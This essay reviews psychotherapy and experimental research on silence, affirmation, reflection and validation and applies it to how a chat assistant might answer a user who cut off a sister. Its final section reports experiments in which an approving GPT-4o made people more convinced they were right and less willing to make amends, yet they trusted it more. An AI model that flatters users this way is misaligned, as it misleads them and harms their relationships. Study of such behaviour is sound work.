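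A 1964 study by Cook suggests that a moderate amount of silence in psychotherapy may be best. *How Silence Contributes to the Performance of Sincerity in Psychotherapy* (Berger and Rae, 2023) reports that Cook compared five cases a therapist had rated successful with five rated unsuccessful, scoring two-minute segments on a scale of change in the client. The highest-scoring segments contained 4 to 20% silence, or roughly 5 to 24 seconds. Segments with more than 20% silence still scored higher than those with less than 4%. The paper also cites a 2013 Japanese study in which sessions with more silence received higher satisfaction ratings.

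Cook counted only silences of at least five seconds that the client ended, so a ten-second silence that the therapist broke would not have counted. His result therefore concerns clients who paused and then went on, as one would expect in a session that was going well.

### Just before and just after

Comparing whole treatments mixes the effects of silence with those of everything else that happened over months. Other researchers have compared the moments just before and after a single silence.

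In *Silence Is Golden*, Hill, Kline and colleagues (2019) studied one successful 73-session course of psychodynamic therapy, a type of treatment descended from psychoanalysis. They coded 183 silences in the first five and last five sessions, most of which fell within the client's own speaking turns. In the last five sessions, the silences were shorter, and the client was more collaborative before and after them. The therapist connected more with the client during these silences, for example by sharing emotion, and the client was more emotional afterwards. Whether collaboration rose or fell from before a silence to after it depended on how long the silence lasted, who broke it and what both people did during it.

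Hill and colleagues concluded that silence helped in this case because the client was insightful and paused a lot anyway, the therapist was comfortable with silence and believed in it, and the two had a strong relationship. But those are good reasons to expect that this therapy would have succeeded even if the therapist had talked more.

Also in 2019, Cuttler and colleagues tried to predict such changes in collaboration from what happened during a silence and from the client's attachment style. Collaboration tended to fall if either person disengaged during the silence. Productive silences were associated with better results mainly among clients with low attachment anxiety, who worry less about being rejected or left.

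Human coders can't easily judge very short silences, so Soma, Wampold and colleagues (2023), in *The silent treatment?*, used automatic processing on 84 recordings of motivational interviewing. They measured silences of 0.2 to 24.01 seconds after the therapist stopped speaking, along with arousal in the client's voice and how positive or negative the client's words were. They expected both the level and the variability of emotional expression to change with the length of the silence. Berger and Rae cite this study and Hill's to support the view that heightened emotional expression may follow silence.

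This design avoids the hindsight in Levitt's categories because software timed every silence without judging whether it was productive. But the therapist's question could still account for both the delay and the emotion in the answer. "Did you drive here?" gets a quick, flat answer, while "What would your son say about your drinking?" probably gets a slow, emotional one.

### What the combined evidence supports

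*Silences in Psychotherapy* (2023) is an integrative review of 33 quantitative and qualitative studies, covering 309 clients (about nine per study) and 209 therapists. It concludes that silences have established associations with good and poor outcomes, and with processes such as insight and disengagement. It recommends that therapists respond to each silence according to its function, supporting productive silences and intervening in obstructive ones.

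The review's title includes the word "meta-analytic," which usually means pooling measured effects into one estimate, but its recommendation rests on a qualitative and integrative synthesis. This combines different kinds of findings, including what clients and therapists said about their sessions. The synthesis supports a reasonable piece of clinical advice and the claim that some kinds of silence are associated with better therapy than others. It doesn't show that a therapist's waiting causes improvement, because the studies of recorded sessions described here only observed what therapists and clients did. Showing causation would require an experiment in which therapists were made to wait at some moments and speak at comparable ones.

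### After the therapist's "mm-hm"

Conversation analysts work from transcripts that record every pause, breath and overlap. They study how the two speakers arrive at a silence and how they treat it afterwards, and don't try to say what the client was thinking. On this view, both speakers create every silence between turns, since either could have ended it.

Knol and colleagues studied a woman in her late fifties whom a male psychodynamic therapist in Belgium was treating for depression. They collected all 74 silences of at least three seconds that followed the therapist's "mh mh", the Dutch equivalent of "mm-hm", in three of the 20 sessions. The therapist hands the turn back to the patient with this sound, so these silences are closer to deliberate holding back than pauses in the middle of the patient's sentence are.

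In 45 of the 74 cases, the patient resumed and developed the same topic. In one passage, she spoke of pity for her mother and for herself, because she had not had the mothering she needed. After almost 12 seconds of silence, she said it made her sad. The therapist repeated a word or two and waited another 22 seconds. She said she had missed her mother and still did. After nearly 26 more seconds, she said in an unsteady voice that this was painful.

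Knol and colleagues suggest that the silence gave her access to deeper layers of memory. Her talk does become more emotional in the transcript, but the therapist was also repeating her words, which is a way of asking for more. The passage doesn't separate the effect of waiting from that of these prompts.

In another 27 cases, the therapist spoke next and changed the topic. In one, during a first session, the patient mentioned that she had stopped taking the stairs at work and that things were going badly again. The therapist said "mh mh", waited almost ten seconds, and then asked whether her first symptoms had come before or after her divorce. Until he spoke, the silence could have become either kind. He may have thought she had finished or wanted to complete her history in that session.

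In the remaining two cases the therapist commented on the silence itself. One silence lasted almost 72 seconds, after some talk about the patient's job in a restaurant. He guessed that she had been lost in thought, and she answered that she had a peaceful feeling. A little later he asked whether she was sleepy, and she said she felt energetic.

Fenner studied silences that the patient didn't end, using 32 videotaped sessions with 28 patients at a training institute in Heidelberg. She searched for places where a patient finished a story, the therapist responded with "hm_hm" or something similar, at least three seconds passed, and the therapist then took up the topic again. She found 21 such silences, involving ten patients and nine therapists and averaging 5.5 seconds.

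Video showed that the patients had usually signalled they were done by letting their voice fall and looking at the therapist. One patient described a flower shop whose window put her in a different state of mind, which she found hard to explain. When she finished, she looked at her therapist, who murmured and went on taking notes. For about eight seconds the patient watched her and twiddled her thumbs. The therapist then asked where the patient was at such moments, and the patient was able to say a little more.

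Fenner argues that silences like this one are often requests for help. By waiting, the therapist implies that the patient can continue alone, but the patient's own silence implies that they can't or have nothing to add. The therapist ended the silence with a question in 11 of the 21 cases, an interpretation in six, a challenge in two, and a rephrasing of what the patient had said in two.

The help didn't always work. One woman said, with a laugh, that part of her always wanted to please everyone but herself. After almost eight seconds, her therapist told her that she could not make herself solely responsible for whether her relationship worked. The woman answered "yes" in an annoyed voice.

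Fenner's results don't contradict those of Knol and colleagues, because she excluded every silence that the patient broke. In her sessions, too, patients more often responded to a murmur by saying more. Her therapists were still in training, and more experienced ones might have spoken sooner or asked about the silence directly. Her cases also show that when an encourager fails, the result can sound just like a patient thinking on an audio recording.

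### When a quick answer is the odd one

In everyday conversation, a delay often signals bad news. People accept an invitation at once but hesitate before declining it. Berger and Rae found the reverse in nine hours of spiritually oriented humanistic therapy between a therapist they call Paula and two clients. A gap followed 120 of Paula's 130 therapeutic questions, and she often treated the ten immediate answers as inadequate.

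One client, Leif, was recovering from alcoholism. When Paula asked whether he missed drinking, he said "No" after half a second, and then "Not really". She replied "Really?", compared drinking with smoking, and listed things he might or might not miss, including falling down drunk, which he said he hadn't usually done. Then she interrupted him to ask, "What about it was so seductive?" Leif took a breath and said he had been thinking about that. With pauses of up to 6.6 seconds, he explained that the main thing he didn't miss was disappointing himself. Paula said "hm" twice and let him go on.

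Berger and Rae conclude that clients use silence to show that they are answering sincerely. That seems right for this pair, but it makes silence weaker evidence of reflection. Leif's quick "No" may have been true. If a therapist questions fast answers and accepts slow ones, clients have a reason to pause, and a coder reading the transcript could class those pauses as reflective. Paula had also replaced a yes-or-no question with an open one, which may have helped the conversation more than waiting did.

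The speakers came from a part of the United States where people talk slowly, so Berger and Rae did not set a fixed length for a gap. They counted a silence as a gap when it did not fit the flow of the talk before it. Misjudging what is normal for a speaker can have serious consequences. Berger and Rae cite research on Australian courts, where lawyers took Indigenous witnesses to be uncooperative because they left long silences before answering. Many of these witnesses were using the silence to prepare an answer.

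### When therapists avoid silence

Therapists say they use silence deliberately. Clara Hill and two colleagues surveyed therapists about it in 2003, and Ladany, Hill and others published interviews the following year. The therapists said they stayed silent so that clients could reflect, feel, take responsibility or continue without interruption. They also used silence to convey respect and empathy, and to give themselves time to observe the client and decide what to say.

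The therapists generally thought silence helped. But they were reporting on their own technique, and a client who felt ignored may not have told them. Some admitted that badly used silence could make a client anxious or leave them feeling criticised or abandoned. Most had learned to use silence through practice and supervision, and had received little instruction in it in graduate school.

In the interviews, therapists typically waited for a sound alliance before using silence and explained to clients how they used it. Experienced practitioners in later interviews agreed that long silences are worst at the start of treatment. They had moved away from the more formal use of silence they learned in training, which one remembered as somewhat hostile. They still allowed some discomfort if they thought the client could use it, which they judged by watching the client's face and posture, relying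 on intuition or asking.

The recordings give some support to the rule about alliance. In *Mind the gap*, pausing was associated with a weaker alliance. In the case Hill and colleagues followed, the silences became more collaborative as treatment went on. Neither result shows that the same silence would have done harm earlier. The rule is also partly self-confirming, because therapists who save silence for strong relationships will mostly see it work there.

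Some of the therapists in the 2004 interviews said they would not use silence with clients who were psychotic, very suspicious, highly anxious, angry, overwhelmed or a danger to themselves or others. They also ruled it out for people new to therapy. Someone who opens a chat assistant for the first time an hour after breaking with a sister is new to the assistant and may well be angry or overwhelmed. Many of these therapists would start by talking to that person.

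## What recorded sessions show about affirming and reflecting

In their 2023 review of several therapist skills, Farber and colleagues judged affirmation and validation demonstrably effective for how clients are doing at the end of treatment. This seems to count against holding affirmation back, but they found no evidence about the immediate effect of an affirming remark, so a therapist can't use their judgement to decide how to answer "I was right, wasn't I?"

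### Feeling valued by the therapist

The judgement draws on studies of positive regard, the accepting attitude that Rogers asked of therapists. Farber and Doolin combined 18 such studies in *Positive Regard and Affirmation* and found a correlation of 0.27 with clients' outcomes, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in those outcomes. A larger meta-analysis from 2019, with 64 studies and 3,528 patients, found a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.14. Some later summaries treat the 0.28 as a correlation, which makes the association look twice as strong.

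Positive regard is broader than affirmation. Researchers often measure it by asking clients, therapists or observers to rate the therapist's attitude, and a client could give a high rating to someone who never told them they were right. A client who is already improving may think better of the therapist, so the rating could partly result from that progress.

*Parsing the within- and between-therapist positive regard–outcome association in cognitive–behavioral therapy* (2025) reduces the second problem by using ratings from early in treatment. In this trial, 19 therapists treated 101 adults with generalised anxiety disorder, which involves constant and excessive worry. Among patients of the same therapist, those who felt more valued early on tended to finish with less worry and distress. But therapists whose patients felt more valued on average did not get better results than their colleagues.

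The trial had so few therapists that it could easily have missed a real difference between them. If the result holds, though, a therapist's general warmth matters less than whether a particular patient feels valued, which depends partly on the patient. A chat assistant's default tone is like a therapist's general manner, so these results give little reason to expect that making every reply warmer would help.

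### Counting reflections

Empathic reflection is the usual alternative to approval, but the evidence for it is weaker than its place in counsellor training suggests. In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) combined results from 43 samples with 2,710 clients to test whether clients did better when therapists made more of these reflections. They counted any remark made mainly to convey understanding, however well or badly it did so.

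Therapists' reflections had almost no relation to outcomes. Across 214 effects, the average correlation was 0.02 with what happened within the session, 0.01 with ratings after the session and 0.03 with outcome after therapy. Complex reflections, in which the therapist guesses at something the client has only implied, did no better than simple restatements. Correlations were slightly higher for reflections of a client's own arguments for change (0.12) and for summaries of several things the client had said (0.15), but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

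Elliott and colleagues probably pulled the average down by entering a result as zero when a study reported only that it was not significant. The true figure could have been small and positive. They also found signs of bias in the other direction and thought that 0.02 might be too high. An earlier tally of 14 studies gives no reason to expect a large hidden benefit, since eight found no association with outcome, five found a negative one and one found a positive one.

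Yet in a separate series of meta-analyses, which shared no studies with this one, Elliott and some of the same colleagues found that therapist empathy as a general quality correlates with outcome at about 0.28. So clients tend to do better with therapists who seem to understand them, but not with therapists who make more remarks meant to show understanding.

### How both results can be true

The simplest explanation is that counting reflections does not distinguish good ones from bad ones. Elliott and colleagues give an example of each from the same successful course of emotion-focused therapy, and a coder would count one reflection in each passage. In the sixth session, the therapist guessed at the self-criticism behind the client's feelings of failure. The client was silent, sighed heavily, waited almost nine more seconds and said "no". Near the end of treatment, the client described standing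 up for herself more and worried that she might overdo it. The therapist immediately summarised this as a healthy balance between taking control and not being too aggressive. The client confirmed it while the therapist was still speaking, and they nodded together.

The successful passage has three steps, which conversation analysts have found repeatedly in recorded therapy:

1. The client describes a difficulty and shows how they feel about it, which gives the therapist something to understand.
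2. The therapist puts that understanding into words.
3. The client confirms or rejects it, and the therapist adjusts if necessary.

A reflection can fail at any of these steps. It may come before the client has said enough, misread what they said, or get the content right but sound much calmer than the client's account. Elliott and colleagues advise therapists to be more tentative the further a reflection goes beyond the client's words, and to take lukewarm agreement as a sign that they have missed the point. They think a therapist trained to notice such signals would have recognised the sigh in the failed example as disagreement. A chat assistant can't hear a sigh in a typed message, so it would have to rely on something like "I guess", or on the user changing the subject.

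This explanation is plausible, but Elliott and colleagues found no quantitative studies comparing skilful with unskilful reflections. They support it with transcripts, in which conversation analysts judge a reflection's success by whether the client agrees and whether the therapeutic work progresses. Agreement alone is a poor test because a flattering reflection would easily win it.

A second explanation is that therapists adjust how much they reflect to fit each client's needs. *Responsiveness in psychotherapy* (1998) argues that an ingredient of therapy can therefore be important without a straight-line relation to outcome. Suppose one client talks freely and needs two reflections in a session, while another struggles to put anything into words and needs ten. If the therapist gives each the right number and both recover, the number of reflections will not predict recovery. The argument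 is sound, but people could use it to excuse any technique that shows no effect. To test it, researchers would have to judge whether each client got what they needed at the time.

The two results also come from different measurements. Observers mostly identify reflections from recordings, while empathy scores can include the client's own impression of the therapist. Some of the 0.28 may therefore come from clients' satisfaction with a treatment that was already working.

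### One remark and the next

Sequential analysis avoids some of these problems by examining what a client says immediately after each kind of therapist remark. Coders divide a transcript into short utterances, label each one, and count how often each kind of client utterance directly follows each kind of therapist utterance. Researchers have used this method most in motivational interviewing, where the theory predicts specific responses. Motivational interviewing distinguishes change talk, which is clients' own arguments for changing, from sustain talk, which is their arguments for staying as they are. Change talk tends to predict better outcomes and sustain talk worse ones.

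Gosens, de Jonge and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability*, did this for 35 sessions with four people in treatment for alcohol or cannabis problems. The table gives some of their results. Its last row combines affirmation with offering support, stressing that the choice is the client's, asking permission, and giving advice with permission.

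| Therapist's remark | Change talk next | Sustain talk next | Neutral talk next | Change talk expected by chance | Odds ratio for change talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects an argument for change (599 times) | 223 (37%) | 15 (3%) | 361 (60%) | 63 | 5.92 |
| Reflects an argument against change (409 times) | 29 (7%) | 125 (31%) | 255 (62%) | 43 | 0.64 |
| Affirms or makes a similar move (412 times) | 44 (11%) | 13 (3%) | 355 (86%) | 43 | 1.02 |

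The percentages are transition probabilities. In the first row, change talk followed 223 of 599 reflections, or 37%. It followed about 10.5% of all therapist remarks, a rate that would produce about 63 cases in 599. Dividing the 223 reflections followed by change talk by the 376 that weren't gives odds of 0.59. The odds for all other remarks were about 0.10, so the odds ratio is roughly 5.9. An odds ratio of 1 means that change talk was as likely after this kind of remark as after the others.

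Clients' responses to reflections therefore differed sharply, and they tended to continue with whichever kind of argument the therapist repeated, for change or against it. An average over both kinds of reflection would hide much of this difference, which may help to explain the near-zero correlations that Elliott and colleagues found. The two sets of figures also use different scales. The odds ratio of 5.92 converts to a correlation of only about 0.2, because more than four-fifths of the change talk followed some other kind of remark.

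Larger studies found the same pattern. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Smoking Cessation* (Dobber, Snaterse and colleagues, 2021) analysed 109 telephone sessions with 24 heart patients. Change talk followed 76% of the coaches' reflections aimed at quitting. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* (Dobber, Latour and colleagues, 2020) studied 66 sessions with 14 patients with schizophrenia who had relapsed after stopping their medication. Reflections in favour of taking it led to change talk 74% of the time, and reflections against taking it led to sustain talk 67% of the time.

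These percentages probably overstate the therapist's influence. A therapist can usually reflect an argument for change only after the client has made one, and a client who has just said they want to quit may well have kept talking about quitting anyway. The analysis accounts for only the one preceding remark, so it can't separate the effect of the reflection from what the client was already inclined to say. It also pools all clients' utterances, which gives talkative clients more weight. The study by Gosens and colleagues had only four clients, so one person could have shaped much of the result.

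Change talk can also be little more than agreement with the therapist. Gosens and colleagues include an exchange in which the therapist says that the client wants to stop smoking weed completely. The client answers "yes", and coders count this as her expressing a desire to change. In the schizophrenia study, one therapist got agreement by asking, "You're sleeping well, aren't you, on these medications?" Dobber and colleagues considered this kind of change talk too poor to count as an active ingredient of the treatment. When a client goes along with a leading question, or a chat assistant goes along with its user, the agreement is weak evidence of what they would have concluded on their own.

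### What follows an affirmation

In the schizophrenia study, Dobber and colleagues expected affirmation to encourage change talk, and grouped it with emphasising the patient's control, asking permission and offering support. Neutral remarks followed these moves 90% of the time and change talk only 6%. Confronting, warning and directing patients, which the method discourages, had nearly the same immediate result: 90% neutral remarks and 7% change talk.

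These results don't show that affirming and confronting people are equally good for them. The method counts both "Thanks" and a question about the next appointment as neutral remarks. Someone who feels respected may also show it by coming back the following week, which this method cannot detect.

Examples from the same study suggest that the form of an affirmation matters. When a therapist told a patient that he was good at fine-tuning his own dose, the patient answered that ten years of experience had made him something of an expert. Another therapist credited a patient with understanding what kept her stable, but in a long summary that also covered medication, alcohol and daily routine. The patient said only "Yes". Dobber and colleagues thought that the summary had weakened the effect. Only a quarter of the therapists' 16 attempts to support a patient's confidence in this way drew the intended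 reaction.

Gosens and colleagues likewise found no increase in change talk after affirmations and similar moves. The odds ratio was 1.02, with a confidence interval of 0.74 to 1.40, so a modest increase or decrease is still possible. Their table also shows that sustain talk, in which clients argue against change, followed these moves only 13 times, about half of the roughly 25 times expected by chance.

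Neither research team examined affirmation separately from the other moves in its group, but Apodaca, Jackson and colleagues did in *Which individual therapist behaviors elicit client change talk and sustain talk* (2016). They coded 29,673 utterances from single sessions with 92 American college students whose university had referred them after an incident involving alcohol. Change talk followed an affirmation 40% of the time, sustain talk 5% and neutral talk 55%. Affirmation was the only behaviour they examined that made both change talk more likely and sustain talk less likely.

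Of the other behaviours, open questions and reflections increased both change talk and sustain talk, while closed questions and giving information reduced both. Apodaca and colleagues did not separate reflections by content, but noted that reflecting a reason to drink would probably get a different response from reflecting a reason to stop.

The difference between 40% in this study and 6% among patients with schizophrenia is less striking than it looks, because change talk was more than twice as common as sustain talk in the students' sessions. A higher figure was therefore likely after almost any remark. The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. Apodaca and colleagues tested 21 pairings of a therapist behaviour with a client response. The p-values for affirmation were 0.013 and 0.012, while those for reflections and open questions were below 0.001. With that many tests, the affirmation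 results could be due to chance. Still, the drop in sustain talk matches what Gosens and colleagues found in a very different group of clients.

The students' situation may have mattered too. A student sent by their university to talk about their drinking probably expects criticism, and has less reason to defend the drinking if the therapist begins by recognising something good about them. A user who asks an assistant to confirm that they were right is hoping for agreement and may not expect criticism, so an affirmation may do less to lower their defences.

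### What the therapist picks out

Counsellors who use motivational interviewing affirm a client's strengths or efforts, and *From Persuasion to Partnership* (2026), a guide to using the method in veterinary practice, explicitly excludes flattery. A therapist might tell one of the students, "You came today even though you were dreading it." Telling that student that the university had overreacted would endorse their view of the incident, and could easily lead to an argument for carrying on as before. The favourable result for affirmation among the students is evidence for remarks about strengths or efforts.

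In the opposite case, a therapist affirms a maladaptive statement, which expresses a belief or habit that keeps the client unwell, such as "There's no point in my trying." Approval could encourage the client to say more of the same, or it could make them feel safe enough to question what they said. Karpiak and Benjamin applied sequential analysis to therapist affirmation in two studies published together in 2004. In 2023, Farber and colleagues judged that there was still no evidence on affirmation's immediate effects, so neither prediction has firm support.

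Reflecting sustain talk, which means repeating a client's arguments against change back to them, is the closest available comparison to endorsing those arguments. In the 2026 study, clients argued against change after 31% of these reflections, compared with about 6% of all therapist remarks. A reflection doesn't express approval, and part of the difference must come from clients continuing with what they were already saying. But if repeating an argument back to someone tends to be followed by more of it, endorsing it seems unlikely to make them reconsider.

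How often a therapist affirms or reflects therefore predicts little about whether the client will benefit. What happens next is more closely connected with what the remark picks out and whether it fits what the client has just said. So reflection is a less neutral way to withhold a verdict than it appears. An assistant could say to the user who told their sister she was dead to them, "You'd had enough of her," or, "You're still asking yourself whether it was right." The assistant doesn't say who was right in either reply, but the first invites more complaints about the sister and the second invites more doubt.

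Until the assistant knows what the sister did, it could mention both sides, as therapists did in some of the sessions about medication. After those two-sided reflections, patients responded with change talk 29% of the time and sustain talk 24%, a much more even split than after one-sided reflections. The assistant could also credit the user for being willing to look again at what they said, an effort it can see in the message.

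## Experiments in which a listener held back

To test whether a listener's silence or murmur causes what the speaker does next, experimenters decide in advance how the listener will behave and assign speakers to listeners, usually at random. This makes the conversations less realistic. The listener is often a student following a script, the speaker is seldom in serious trouble, and the two may spend only five minutes together.

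### What a murmur rewards

One of the oldest of these experiments tested whether "mm-hm" is neutral. In *The reinforcing effect of two spoken sounds on the frequency of two responses*, Greenspoon (1955) gave people fifty minutes to say as many words as they could. After every plural noun, the experimenter murmured an approving "mmm-hmm" to one group, a discouraging "huh-uh" to a second, and neither to a third. According to EBSCO's *Verbal Conditioning*, people who heard "mmm-hmm" used more than twice as many plural nouns, while those who heard "huh-uh" used fewer.

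Greenspoon had Carl Rogers's therapy in mind, according to Behavior Analysis History's *Greenspoon, Joel*. He argued that a non-directive therapist's "um-hmm" reinforces what the client has just said, which would make the client say more of it. A therapist who meant only to show attention would then be steering the conversation. *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*, which reports two follow-up experiments, adds that Greenspoon's participants couldn't report either the murmur or the change in their own speech. That finding is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because he interviewed people afterwards and excluded those who had noticed the connection from his analysis.

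Listing words is very different from telling a counsellor about a sister, and someone with a story to tell is presumably harder to steer than someone who is running out of words. The listener also murmured after only one kind of word. A therapist who murmurs at every pause doesn't favour any topic, but few listeners respond that evenly. If an assistant answered each complaint about the sister with "I see" and ignored each doubt, it could plausibly draw out more complaints. Clients in motivational interviewing likewise tended to continue with whichever side of the argument the therapist reflected.

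A listener can also change how much people say. In *Interviewer influence on durations of interviewee speech*, Matarazzo, Weitman and colleagues had an interviewer ask open questions and keep each comment to either five or ten seconds. The conversations seemed to be ordinary non-directive interviews, but the answers became strikingly longer or shorter as the interviewer's comments did. Irwin (1975) cites a later finding from Matarazzo's group that effective counsellors waited longer before responding and that their clients then talked more. So a listener who wants to hear more can either wait longer before responding or speak for longer.

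*Listeners as Co-Narrators* (Bavelas, Coates and Johnson, 2000) describes earlier research in which people giving instructions over an intercom used more words when the listener could give less feedback. The speakers were probably working harder to be understood. A client who fills a therapist's silence may be doing the same, so we can't tell from a word count alone whether the client is reflecting.

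### Listeners who lost the story

Bavelas and colleagues wanted to know what a listener contributes while someone else tells a story. They paired strangers at a Canadian university and asked one person in each pair to describe a close call. They then sorted the listeners' reactions into generic and specific responses. A generic response, such as a nod or "mhm", would suit almost any story. A specific response, such as a look of fear when a stranger in the story orders the narrator into his car, suits only that moment.

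In the first experiment, with 39 pairs, most listeners either just listened or prepared to summarise or retell the story. The others had to count the days until Christmas while the narrator talked. The attentive listeners made about 13 generic and four specific responses a minute, while those counting made about six generic responses and almost no specific ones. Three raters who saw only the narrator's half of the video scored the storytelling at 3.1 out of 5 with an attentive listener and 2.15 with a distracted one. Other raters, who read only a summary of each story, judged the plots to have equal potential.

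One weakness of that experiment was that both people had heard the instructions, so the narrators knew that no one was following the story and may not have bothered to tell it well. In the second experiment, with 24 pairs, the narrators knew only that the listener would be listening for something. Half of the listeners followed the story, and the other half pressed a hidden button whenever they heard a word beginning with "t". The listeners with the button looked at the narrator and attended closely to every word, but they missed the meaning. Their generic responses fell only to about 80% of the normal rate, while their specific responses fell from 2.2 a minute to 0.08.

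The endings of the stories suffered most. Bavelas and colleagues counted faults such as an abrupt finish, or justifying why the danger had been real. Endings averaged 0.4 faults out of a possible three when the listener followed the story and 2.25 when the listener counted words. One skilful narrator, a logger, described running from a falling tree that clipped his foot. The listener gave a slight nod and a smile. The logger then lost his rhythm, explained the danger again and remarked, "I don't know how exciting that is".

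Bavelas and colleagues say they couldn't establish statistically that the narrator faltered because nobody winced. A flat telling also gives a listener less to react to, so the narrator and listener influence each other. The researchers add that generic responses are the most common kind in normal listening and are not inferior. Other researchers who used a similar distraction found that narrators remembered less of what they had told, and that people describing a proud or shameful experience told shorter stories.

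Bavelas and colleagues extend the result to therapists who are preoccupied with a diagnosis or the client's body language, and to interviewers who try not to react for fear of influencing the answers. An unresponsive interviewer probably influences them anyway. But the distracted listeners had withdrawn their attention, which is different from withholding approval. Someone can respond closely to a story without judging the person telling it. Wincing at the falling tree, for example, doesn't imply that the logger was wise to stand there. A chat assistant can't wince, so its nearest equivalent is a reply that picks up a detail of the story. A typed "mm-hm" wouldn't show the same attention, because listeners could still produce that kind of response after they had lost track of the story.

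An attentive listener who stays quiet may do no worse than one who murmurs. In *The effect of nonlexical verbal signals on the perceived authenticity*, 81 people in Germany spent five minutes describing a difficult experience at work to a student interviewer. The interviewer kept eye contact and either stayed silent, occasionally said "mmh", or occasionally said "mmh-mmh-mmh". On a six-point scale of authenticity, speakers rated the silent interviewer 5.30, the one who said "mmh" 5.24, and the one who said "mmh-mmh-mmh" 4.78. The researchers had expected the single "mmh" to come across best. Only the difference between silence and "mmh-mmh-mmh" was statistically reliable, and ratings of how empathic or understanding the interviewer seemed did not differ reliably.

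With 27 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The murmurs were rare, about one a minute, whereas the attentive listeners in Bavelas's first experiment nodded, murmured or otherwise reacted every three and a half seconds. Nobody filmed the German interviewers, so the silent ones may have shown interest through their facial expressions. The result supports the fairly narrow claim that a few murmurs add little when speakers can already see that someone is listening.

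### Dismissing a feeling or leaving it alone

Experiments on validation come closer to the choice an assistant faces. In 2011, Chad Shenk and Alan Fruzzetti compared people who received validating replies during stressful tasks with people who were told that their feelings made no sense. The validated group felt less distress and showed less bodily arousal. Validation may have helped, invalidation may have hurt, or both.

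Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues, in *The Power of Invalidating Communication*, added a group that received no feedback. They gave 90 healthy volunteers three rounds of mental arithmetic that nobody could finish in time. After each round, people in two groups told the experimenter how they felt. The experimenter answered one group with remarks such as "I felt exactly the same way when I did the task" and the other with remarks such as "you shouldn't be as stressed/frustrated as this". The no-feedback group typed their feelings into an online form.

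Giving people no feedback did them little measurable harm. On a four-point scale of how safe they had felt, the validated group averaged 3.83, the group without feedback 3.77 and the invalidated group 3.27. Of the ten people who said they wouldn't take part again, eight were from the invalidated group. Heart rate also followed a worse course over the session in that group than in the other two. Greville-Harris and colleagues concluded that avoiding invalidation may matter more than adding validation.

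This is encouraging for an assistant that acknowledges less without disputing what the user feels, but the evidence has gaps. Invalidated people reported a worse mood than validated people, but not a significantly worse one than people who got no feedback, so the mood ratings don't settle the original question. Skin conductance, another measure of arousal, was lower in the group without feedback than in either of the other groups, perhaps because talking to any stranger is arousing. The volunteers were also young, had no history of psychological disorder and were upset about arithmetic.

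The group without feedback also had no listener. Its members wrote to a form, which nobody expects to answer, so their experience was closer to keeping a diary than to watching someone choose to stay silent. The experiment didn't test how people react when they expect an answer and don't get one, as when a user asks "I was right, wasn't I?" and gets an evasive reply.

Ohio State University's *The power of validation in helping people stay positive* describes an experiment on anger. Students, 307 of them according to Guideposts' *I understand why you feel that way*, told a researcher about a time they had been intensely angry, such as over a partner's infidelity or trouble with a roommate. The researcher either validated the anger, with remarks such as "Of course you'd be angry about that", or invalidated it. Nearly all the students' moods fell as they relived the event. The moods of those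 who felt validated soon returned to their starting level, while the others' moods kept getting worse. Like Shenk and Fruzzetti's comparison, this experiment can't show whether validation improved moods or invalidation kept them low.

One of the invalidating lines was "Why would that make you angry?" This is an open question, but answering it means defending a feeling. The assistant could instead ask the user with the sister about events, with "What happened before you said it?" That seems less likely to feel invalidating, though none of these experiments compared the two questions.

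A single clumsy reply may do little harm. *The who and what of validation* describes an experiment in which people imagined an upsetting scene and then received only ten seconds of invalidation. Their heart rate fell and they felt more positive, possibly because any feedback was a relief after the scene or because it surprised them. Earlier experiments typically repeated the feedback over about half an hour of difficult tasks. Ten dismissive replies in one chat may therefore do more harm than one.

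Exposure therapists worry that reassurance interferes with learning, but it can also feel like dismissal. Greville-Harris and colleagues cite research in which doctors told patients that they had no underlying disease, and the patients felt that nobody had taken the problem seriously. When doctors called a symptom normal without engaging with the worry behind it, some patients described more symptoms to make the doctor listen. One of the validating lines in Greville-Harris and colleagues' own experiment, "lots of people have said that they felt that way", also tells someone that their reaction is normal. It comforted people who had failed at arithmetic, but a frightened patient could well hear it as a brush-off.

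### An assistant that takes sides

Cheng and colleagues tested how an assistant's verdict affects people in a quarrel. For the experiment with imagined quarrels, they chose four Reddit posts in which the community had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. They used GPT-4o's answers as the approving replies, then had the model rewrite each one to reach the opposite verdict, using the human commenter's arguments but keeping the original style. The model also wrote a version of each reply in the tone of a close friend. Participants read one scenario and one reply, wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, and answered questions as if they were the poster.

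In the second experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their past that closely resembled one of four types, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. Each participant then discussed the conflict with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. Half got a version told to treat the participant's conduct as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other half got one told to treat it as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues checked that the approving version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

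The table shows how people who met the approving assistant differed from those who met the disapproving one.

| Measure | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.04 points higher (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 1.45 points lower (28%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
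| Likelihood of using the assistant again | 13% higher | 13% higher |
| Trust in its ability and reliability | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in its morals and integrity | 6% higher | 9% higher |

The points are on a scale from 1 to 7, and the percentages compare the two groups' average ratings, so a fall of 28% doesn't mean that 28% of people refused to apologise. Willingness to repair combined three statements: that one should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about oneself. The effects hardly changed when the researchers accounted for age, personality, attitudes to AI and other traits. They found no type of person that the approving assistant affected reliably more or less than others.

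The effects on judgement were much smaller in the live chats, though half a point is still a noticeable shift from one short conversation. People know far more about their own quarrels than they can learn about a stranger's from four paragraphs, and many had probably made up their minds long before the experiment.

However, one assistant took the user's side and the other took the opposite side, so neither held back. The results are therefore ambiguous in the same way as the early research on validation. Approval may have made people less willing to apologise, disapproval may have made them more willing, or both. People who used an assistant that only asked questions might have responded like either group or somewhere in between. To find out, researchers would need a third assistant that takes no side, like the neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and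 less satisfying*.

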